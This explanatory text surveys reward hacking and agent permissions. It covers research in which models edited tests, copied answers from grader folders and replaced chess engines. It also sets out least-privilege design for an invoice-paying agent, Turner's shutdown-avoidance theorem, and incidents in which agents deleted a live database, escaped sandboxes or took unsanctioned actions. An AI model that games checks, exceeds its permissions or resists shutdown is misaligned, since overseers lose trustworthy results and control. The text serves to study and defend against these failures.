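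### How a new ability can make a score hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that shows where the available actions come in. They compare a proxy reward and a true reward over a set of policies. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

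Here J is the total reward a policy can expect. Switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot that gets one point for each room it cleans, although its owner cares about some rooms more than others:

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |

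Suppose the robot's battery lasts for only one room. All three rooms score the same on the proxy, so the robot may pick the wrong one, but it can't raise its proxy score by choosing a room with a lower true reward. If the battery lasts for two rooms, the robot can clean the attic and the bedroom, which scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less to the owner. The longer battery has made the rewards hackable without changing them. Adding more abilities can't reverse this, because both of the conflicting policies remain available.

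A short list of actions doesn't guarantee safety either, because an agent can choose among its actions at random. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The outcomes are in the same order on both rewards, but a coin toss between the worst and the best averages 1.5 on both. The coin toss therefore has a higher proxy reward than the middle outcome but a lower true reward.

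Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all such randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score. For a finite set of policies, they show that a more useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite result by adding a condition that rules out sets where the policies differ along only a single line.

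*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition of an unhackable proxy is far too restrictive to be useful. Skalse and colleagues also call their definitions conservative, because the proxy and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders even if training never leads from one policy to the other. The theory therefore explains how a new ability can make an exploit possible, but only experiments can show whether agents use it.

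### Finer control over a car

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the most direct experiment on the action space in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars, and the other cars follow a model of human driving. The true reward favours short journeys and smooth driving.

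One of the flawed proxies replaces journey time with average speed. Suppose 19 cars are driving on a highway at 20 metres per second, and the agent's car is waiting to join them. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average speed is 18. If it stays where it is, the average is 19, because only one car in 20 is standing still. Over 1,800 metres, every car's journey takes 100 seconds if the agent's car merges. If it waits for ten minutes, the average journey rises to 120 seconds. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to keep the car off the highway.

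Pan and colleagues varied the action space by rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. If accelerations run from −3 to 3, for example, an ε of 1 leaves seven choices and an ε of 0.1 leaves 61. As ε shrank and the agent's control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly level while the true reward fell.

This is some evidence that finer control can make a flawed reward more harmful. But the agent seems to have settled on different behaviour that scored about the same and was worse for drivers. If the extra precision had put a new exploit within reach, one would expect the score to rise. The result also comes from one environment and one size of network. The paper is best known for sharp drops in true reward, such as the one where cars stopped merging, but those appeared when the researchers varied the size of the network.

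Their other environments give little support to the idea that more options lead to more exploits. The agent in the epidemic simulation had only three actions: to tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. When the proxy ignored political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and earned less true reward. The *Riverraid* agent had 18 actions, but larger networks did not earn less true reward under either of its two proxies. Some *Riverraid* agents did exploit a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, which earned them a high score for surviving without shooting.

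### A walker that stopped using its feet

A designer can also expand what an agent can do without changing its controls. *AI Finds A Way* describes a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. In such tasks, designers usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and prevents the robot's thrashing on the ground from disrupting training. Researchers who wanted as many different gaits as possible removed this limit.

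The researchers sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no robot could walk if each foot almost never did. The walker immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its motor commands were the same as before, but they could now lead to positions that had previously ended the attempt.

The gait is a better example of the range of behavior an agent can find than of an exploit. The researchers' method rewarded new ways of moving, so the walker did what they had asked in a way they had thought impossible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a similar result from a search for different gaits in a six-legged robot. When the goal was a fast gait in which no foot touched the ground, the search found one where the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

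*AI Finds A Way* describes another case that is closer to an exploit. Agents learning to fight small battles in *StarCraft II* used only ordinary movement to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their soldiers and fought well, so the agents' rewards rose although they had not learned to fight. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

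An action space can be wide even when designers have deliberately removed options. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. They left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. Because a physical circuit can also respond to its surroundings, the search was able to find circuits that picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell scored only two milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the borrowed signals were stable for that long.

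*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 such cases, chosen because they were surprising. They show what can happen when an agent's actions reach further than its designers expect, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because the collection leaves out all the agents that behaved as intended.

### Changing the chess game

A model that can only submit legal chess moves has to win by playing well. With access to a shell, it may also be able to change the files or programs that run the game. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research tested language models with this kind of access, and some tampered with the game instead of playing it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes models replacing the opposing chess program with a dummy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among the models that behaved this way.

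This exploit required shell access, since no legal chess move replaces the opponent. It is less clear what the behaviour reveals about the models. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the chess study and 18 others in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They considered the study's measurement of reward hacking reasonable but advised caution about how much of the behaviour it covered and whether the findings would apply to ordinary use. They criticised the study's prompts, its imprecise definition of the behaviour and the small number of prompt variations.

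Uuk and colleagues classed the study as "weakly plausible" evidence that AI systems engage in reward hacking. The label describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the behaviour is unlikely. It also rests on judgement, since three authors scored each study and settled disagreements by majority vote.

The criticism of the prompts is serious because small changes in wording can have large effects. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by violating the written instructions. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt, but 1 percent of the time with a prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A chess study with few variations in its prompt can't show how much of the behaviour comes from the wording.

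### Blocking access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues also varied what the agents could access. They took tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, and altered the automated tests to contradict the task descriptions. They either changed one expected answer or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with a changed answer and 54 percent of those with conflicting tests.

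In the standard setting, agents could read and edit the test files. Hiding the files reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. With read-only access, agents did well on the solvable tasks and could no longer cheat by editing the tests, though they could still write code that handled the tests as special cases.

How much the read-only setting helped depended on how a model tended to cheat. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, and blocking edits was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider variety of methods, so the same restriction can leave them with several alternatives.

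Giving an agent more tools can also encourage cheating. Agents with a shell, Python, a text editor and a tool for recording thoughts solved more of the ordinary SWE-bench tasks than agents with a shell alone, but they also cheated more on the impossible ones. A shell can already edit files and run Python, so the added tools mostly gave agents new ways to do what they could already do. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models cheated more with these tools because they had mostly trained with similar ones.

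A new action can also make exploits less common if it gives agents an honest way to stop. When the researchers let agents end an attempt by reporting that the task needed human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, the agents had to keep working while receiving messages that their solutions had failed.

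In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied two ways an agent could get a false score on machine-learning tasks. It could change the code that calculated its score, or it could use the test data during training. They ran scripted attacks that tried both. Scoring with a protected copy of the code stopped only the first, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the second. Using both measures together stopped every attack.

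The researchers then ran two small open-weight models without telling them to cheat. Each model tried to change the scoring code in exactly half of its runs, but these changes had no effect on the score once the researchers used protected code. None of the models' training runs read the test data, even where nothing prevented it. The researchers ran each model as two different agents, so one agent may have always tried to change the code while the other never did. Results this uniform are weak evidence of how more capable models would behave.

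### Thirteen models with the same tools

Thaman's benchmark compares models while keeping their tools constant. Each agent has a shell and a Python interpreter and can read and write files, but it has no internet access. Agents get 15 minutes for a task such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing damaged files. Unlike the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, these can be solved honestly.

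In one task, the agent has to find certain records in a large log file. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. A folder next to the log holds information meant for the grading program, including the answers. In one run, o3 found this folder and copied the answers in two calls. Its result was correct, but the benchmark also recorded an exploit. Other exploits include changing the code that measures performance and inventing results for a skipped step.

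The table shows six of the 13 models. The harder tasks have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks.

| Model | Success | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

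Every model had the same tools and could reach the same flaws, but exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from zero to 13.9 percent. A broad action space is therefore not enough on its own to produce exploits. General skill doesn't explain the difference either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful at the tasks.

The two DeepSeek models allow a more precise comparison because they share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. This suggests that the later training caused the difference, but the effect can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone because other parts of that training also differed.

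The small percentages need some caution. Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4 percent for one model on one type of task, which would require more than 200 observations. The paper describes only about 60 scored steps for each combination of model and task type, plus a few longer sequences. The overall pattern probably holds because the gap between the DeepSeek models is large, but the exact figures may not.

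All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks. Thaman argues that shortcuts become more attractive as honest work becomes more demanding. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. According to the paper, both versions offered the same opportunities for exploits. But it also lists extra decoys among the changes made for the harder tasks, and if these include misleading files or cached answers, the harder tasks may have offered more shortcuts.

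Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, where agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. Simpler programs may be easier to cheat on when no honest solution exists, whereas a shortcut saves more work on harder tasks that can be solved honestly.

Exploits also became more common when an agent had to complete several steps in a row, and the rise was sharpest in sequences of five. The fifth step was the first where the grader used hidden data, so the agent could no longer check its own work. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a related pattern in 456 agent runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking. Agents usually did legitimate work first and turned to an exploit partway through. In some exploits, an agent first gained control of a file or setting that the evaluation relied on, then used it to influence the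 score. Checking only the starting conditions or the final answer would miss such an exploit.

### What hardening changed

Thaman also tested four ways to harden the environment against exploits: restricting which files agents could read, randomising file names or intermediate results, protecting the grading program and making it stricter, and checking that agents had carried out each step. The agents kept the same tools throughout.

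| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Restricted file access only | 4.1% |
| Randomised results only | 5.2% |
| Protected and stricter grading only | 3.8% |
| Checks on each step only | 4.4% |
| All four measures | 0.8% |

Together, the measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent. Task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the agents could do the work about as well without the shortcuts.

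Some of this reduction may come directly from removing shortcuts that the benchmark's designer had put there, since agents can't copy answers from a folder that has been removed. Thaman states that the original environment contained no deliberately planted exploits and was meant to resemble ordinary benchmarks, which often keep grading files where agents can read them. But the paper also describes decoys in the original environment and a decoy folder that the restricted version removes.

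The separate tests suggest that restricting file access accounted for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the total reduction in the exploit rate. On its own, it lowered the rate by 2.4 points. If the four measures acted independently, the other three would have brought the rate down to about 2.1 percent, and restricting file access would account for the remaining drop of 1.3 points. This range is a generous estimate of the share due to planted shortcuts, because the restriction also removed other files.

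Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better grading and checking. These measures mainly fix flaws in the scoring, while restricting file access mainly limits what agents can reach. The two overlap, because protecting the grading program also prevents agents from changing it. The lower rate shows that a given model had fewer ways to succeed dishonestly, not that the models became more honest.

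### Shortcuts inside the data

Restricting an agent's actions is less useful when the flaw lies in the task itself. Prasad and colleagues built BaitBench to study shortcuts that exploit such flaws. An agent gets a table of data and writes a program that predicts one column from the others. It can test its program any number of times on a public set of examples. The researchers then check the program on a hidden set where the shortcut no longer works.

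In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as one person or device. The value y that the agent has to predict is

y = β·x + b_e + noise

x is a list of 50 measurements, and β contains the weights that connect them to y. A program can legitimately learn these weights and apply them to any source. The term b_e is a fixed amount for source e that doesn't depend on the measurements. Because the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, a program can look up a source's past values and recover b_e from them. The hidden set contains only new sources, so the lookup fails there.

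A second task contains near-copies of the test examples in the training data. In a third, the labels are random, so a program that doesn't cheat can do no better than guess. During the experiments, the instructions let the agent edit only its solution file, but that was enough to exploit any of these shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues mention large action spaces and broad permissions as reasons why automated research is prone to reward hacking, but they didn't vary either one.

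Researchers tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Two language models judged the runs and classed 57.1 percent as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent on the task with shared sources, 72.5 percent on the one with near-copies and 16.3 percent on the one with random labels.

These figures aren't comparable with Thaman's, because BaitBench defines reward hacking much more broadly. Its judges could count a run as reward hacking if the submitted program did much better on the public test than on the hidden one, even if the agent got there through ordinary optimisation. Looking up a source's past values can also be good statistical practice, as when a company wants predictions for its existing customers and uses what it already knows about them. The lookup is a mistake only if the program has to work for new customers.

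For half of the runs, the researchers therefore added a rule that warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources. The overall rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. In a further test, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

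The warning's small effect makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation. In most runs that both judges flagged, another language-model judge found that the agent showed awareness of the shortcut. Such awareness didn't always mean that the agent considered the shortcut wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its flagged runs and questioned its validity in 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent but still submitted the result.

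Taking away the shell or hiding the grading program would not remove these shortcuts, because the task requires the agent to read the training data and write a program. The designers could instead put each source entirely in either the training data or the public test. The lookup would then fail during the agent's own experiments, and a program that learned the real relationship would score higher.

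## How much to let a deployed agent do

Some exploits disappear only when designers fix the task. Others depend on what the agent can reach, which the deployer has to decide in advance. For example, a company might use an agent to read suppliers' bills, match them with orders and prepare payments. The company would have to make a decision about this agent for each of the three senses of breadth.

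The company first has to decide which tools to list for the agent. For a capable model, this choice mainly affects cost and reliability, since giving coding agents the same abilities through different tools barely changed their success in tests. Removing a tool from the list doesn't necessarily remove the ability it provided. An agent without a payment tool may still be able to send money if it has a shell and can read the file that holds the bank password.

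The company also has to decide whether the agent may write and run code. With code, the agent can check 4,000 invoices in one go, but it can also repeat a mistake on all of them before anyone looks. Limits on the combined total of the agent's actions therefore matter more once it can run loops, because limits on single actions protect the company less.

The last decision is which files, accounts and parts of the network the agent can reach, and how much money it can use. This largely determines how bad a mistake can be. A script that overwrites every supplier's address could stop a month's payments if it runs on the original records, but does no harm if it runs on a spare copy. Together, the three decisions set the agent's *action surface*, which is everything it is able and permitted to do.

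### Least privilege

The standard advice on reach is the principle of *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents, errors and attacks. The principle also applies within a program, so if only one part of the invoice system sends payments, only that part should have the bank password.

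The principle is easiest to apply to a program that does the same thing every time. An engineer can read the code of a payroll program, list the files it opens and block everything else. An agent chooses its method while it works, and the permissions it needs depend on that choice. In the spreadsheet task, for example, clicking, calling a tool and running a script each need different permissions.

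People also find it hard to state what they want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what people want and what they have written down the *requirement gap*. According to the paper, nobody can be sure of having closed it, because people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind it, they discover some of their wishes only when they see the software at work, and they can't go through every situation the software might meet. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

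Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating software written by agents as possibly compromised, limiting what it can affect, and revising the requirements as evidence comes in from use. This favours starting with few permissions and adding more later, because a missing permission usually causes a failure that someone notices, whereas an unnecessary one can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

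Too few permissions can also cause trouble, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish a task may look for an illegitimate one. In the impossible programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated far less often when it could stop and report that a task needed human attention. An agent with narrow permissions therefore needs a way to ask for more permissions or hand the task back.

### A general tool in a closed room, or narrow tools

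Engineers disagree about how to apply least privilege to a capable agent. One approach is to give it a shell or a code interpreter and tightly restrict the environment where its commands run. The agent might work on copies of the files, without a network connection, for at most an hour.

The main advantage is that designers don't have to predict the agent's methods. They have to decide which files go in, what comes out and whether anything can connect to the outside. They can reuse the same boundary for thousands of tasks, so it is worth testing thoroughly. Capable models also work well with a shell, and designers don't have to write and maintain a tool for every operation.

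OpenAI strengthened such boundaries after one of its research models broke out of isolation in July 2026 and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers can still run code that models write, but only inside stronger sandboxes, according to SecurityWeek. The company also redrew its network boundaries so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back *standing privileges*, which are permissions that are always active.

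The other approach is to give the agent narrow tools for each task. A tool can enforce business rules, which is hard to do with a boundary around a shell. For example, a payment tool might accept only an invoice number, then look up the amount in the approved order and the bank account in the supplier's record. The agent could still choose the wrong invoice, but it couldn't enter a different amount or account. The request "pay invoice 2041" is also much quicker for a person to understand than a 60-line script.

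Designers of narrow tools still have to anticipate how the tools might be combined, since tools that are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, if an agent that pays invoices is given one more tool, for updating suppliers' bank details, it can send money to any account by changing a supplier's details and then paying that supplier's invoice.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the work can stay inside the sandbox. An agent that fixes a bug in a copy of the software can do almost all of its work there, and a person can inspect the result before using it. The invoice agent has to act outside the sandbox because it makes real payments. The two approaches combine well for such jobs. The agent can use code freely to read and compare invoices inside the sandbox, and a narrow payment tool can be its only way to move money.

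### Forms of permission

Several kinds of limit can make a permission smaller without removing it. The settings in this table are invented.

| Limit | Setting for the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Can open orders but not change them | It passes on confidential prices |
| Spending cap | $500 per payment and $5,000 per day | It makes many small wrong payments |
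| Reversibility | Payments wait 24 hours before they go out | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Expiry | Payment rights last for one hour on Fridays | It makes a mistake during that hour |
| Human approval | A person confirms each new supplier | The person doesn't check |

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. Read access can't damage a file, but an agent that can also send messages could leak its contents. The glossary uses *confinement* for the harder task of letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release them. An agent that reads confidential contracts is much easier to confine if it has no internet access. Reading can also influence what the agent does next, since an outside document may contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate it.

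A spending cap should limit the total as well as each payment. With only a $500 limit per payment, an agent could spend $500,000 by sending 1,000 payments, or pay a $50,000 bill in 100 parts. The bank or the payment system should enforce both limits, because an agent can fail to follow a cap that exists only in its instructions.

An agent needs less foresight when its actions can be undone, much as a Sokoban player would if they could pull boxes as well as push them. A company can make more actions reversible by keeping old versions of files, delaying deletions and holding payments for a day. But it can't take back a secret once someone has read it, and even a reversible mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time.

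Expiring permissions are common in ordinary computing. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* cites sudo on Unix and User Account Control on Windows, which let a user apply administrator rights temporarily for a particular task. An agent could likewise receive payment rights only during the weekly payment run. If the run were on Friday, a thief who stole the agent's credentials on Monday could not make payments until then, and the company would have four days to cancel them.

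Human approval is an example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a *prescript*, a rule that someone must follow before getting access. It gives a person the chance to judge each request, and it works only if they do. There is little direct evidence on how often users approve an agent's requests without checking them. Software can record how many requests a user accepted and how fast, but a high acceptance rate may mean that most requests were fine.

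The workload alone gives reason for doubt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent makes 1,000 requests a month, one of them harmful, and that a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours. If the reviewer checks one request in five and approves the rest unchecked, the harmful one has an 80 percent chance of passing. Requiring approval only for new suppliers and unusually large payments might leave 30 requests, which a person could check in an hour.

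Even careful approval can fail if the reviewer sees one action at a time, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something no one would have approved. OpenAI gives this warning in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports that an internal model built for very long tasks got around limits on its access. Earlier models had usually stopped at such limits, so a restriction that holds for one model may not hold for its successor.

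OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

### A worked example with invented figures

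Suppose the company receives 100 invoices a month. The agent prepares all the payments, and an employee sends them, which costs $15 of working time per invoice. Of the 100 invoices, 70 are for $500 or less, 20 are larger, and 10 are disputed and need a person in any case. If the agent sent payments itself, it would make a mistake on 0.1 percent of them, and the company would lose the full amount of each of those payments.

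| Change | More invoices automated | Saving per month | Highest expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent send payments up to $500 | 70 | $1,050 | $35 |
| Then remove the cap | 20 | $300 | $1,000 |

The first loss is 70 × $500 × 0.001. The second is 20 × $50,000 × 0.001, assuming that each of the 20 larger invoices could be as high as $50,000. Permission to send small payments is therefore worth at least $1,015 a month, while removing the cap could cost $700 a month more than it saves.

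The general rule is that automating a payment pays off if

s > p · L

where s is the saving, p is the error rate and L is the loss from an error. With a saving of $15 and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the break-even amount is $15,000. By this sum, the best cap is well above $500, though still far below $50,000. The result is very sensitive to the error rate, which the company may not know well. At 1 percent, the break-even amount drops to $1,500.

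The sum also leaves out how errors cluster. If the 70 small payments fail independently, the chance of at least one mistake in a month is about 7 percent, and the company will rarely lose more than $500. But errors can share a cause, such as an update that makes the agent misread a new invoice format. If all 70 payments fail together once in 1,000 months, the expected loss is still $35 a month, but the company loses $35,000 at once when it happens. Without a cap, it could lose $1 million at once on the 20 large payments. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should not base its decision on the average loss.

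An error rate of 0.1 percent on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how often the agent will err on invoices designed to fool it. A fraudster who finds a fake invoice that works will send more, probably for $499 each to stay under the cap per payment. That cap therefore limits the total loss only if there is also a limit on the daily total.

The agent may also exploit its own permissions. If the company scores it by the number of invoices it closes, it can raise its score by paying doubtful invoices or by splitting a large payment to get under the cap. The calculation treats the error rate as fixed, but here it depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Better checks can help without making the agent much less useful. In Thaman's tests, hardening the environment cut exploits sharply and left task success almost unchanged.

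### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

An agent might also try to keep or extend the permissions the company grants it, because they are useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related theorem about *Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is a model of a world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

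Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: shut down, idle in room A or idle in room B. It cares about its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state where it settles matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the optimal agent stays on. If there are 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, shutdown is best in 1% of the possible assignments.

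The proof pairs every reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome with one that makes room A best, by swapping the rewards for those two outcomes. More alternatives to shutdown allow more swaps. The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set.

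Turner and colleagues measure power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from there, with later rewards discounted by γ. E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, since the agent can only collect that state's reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

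Like empowerment, this measure depends on which outcomes the agent can reach, so a duplicate "pay" button doesn't increase it. Access to a bank account adds outcomes, which the agent would lose if it were shut down. Turner and colleagues also suggest, without proof, that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power.

A preference for keeping options open can lead to caution as well as resistance to shutdown. The same theory suggests that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options.

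### How far the theorem applies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states. Trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The researchers expected their main conclusions to carry over, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this as a reason not to apply the theorem directly to trained systems.

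The word "most" is another weak point, because the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that predicting how real agents will behave requires knowing which values training is likely to produce. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every alternative at 2 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on.

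Thorstad also shows that the counting argument depends heavily on how one defines the states. One example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With ten such states and two alternatives outside, a harmless state is best in ten of 12 cases, so the same argument predicts that the agent will enter Dreamland. Either this is an easy fix for the problem, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

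The theorem also doesn't establish that agents will take resources from people. Turner and colleagues offer that as a conjecture. Thorstad objects that the claim that agents avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they seek control over humanity, and that an agent could use power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to benefit people if that were its goal.

These objections are strong reasons not to use the theorem as a forecast. The theorem is still a good reason to avoid designs in which shutdown depends on the agent's cooperation, since staying on can be useful even to an agent with an ordinary goal. That precaution has few drawbacks, even if the tendency to avoid shutdown turns out to be weak in practice.

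### What has happened in use

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that can connect only to a development database can't delete the live one, even if it ignores its instructions.

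A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from these actions.

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but the connection also let them send data out. A list of approved download sites might have met the need while giving the agents far less access.

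The permissions don't explain everything, since AISI found no such actions in the other 112 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. This comparison is rough, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and the runs were not fully independent. Across all the runs, the behaviour appeared in 8 percent, which is too few to support the conclusion in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents will improvise harmful tactics as soon as they have the means.

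The task itself also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking them. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. No one had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or tell how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

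AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and it is building monitoring that can block actions while a test is running. It says human judgement stopped the worst outcomes, though sometimes only narrowly.

OpenAI has gone further for models in training, announcing in October 2026 that its most advanced models would train without internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models found new ways out when it used them to attack the new boundaries, which is a reason to keep testing a sandbox after building it.

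OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out a policy for models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the policy bans internet access only in the first of three stages. During this research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it outside isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. The last stage is release to customers.

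OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a major change in risk. It monitors all of the model's activity at this stage, especially for attempts to send out confidential data. As a rule, employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must also turn on an automatic reviewer that flags potentially dangerous actions and refers them to the user. This gives the user fewer requests to judge, but they may never see a danger the reviewer misses.

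The policy allows an agent a wider range of actions as evidence about the model accumulates. This resembles the principle of least privilege, applied to a worker whose methods nobody knows in advance. The policy is stricter during research partly because researchers sometimes run much larger groups of agents than customers do, including 10,000 that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

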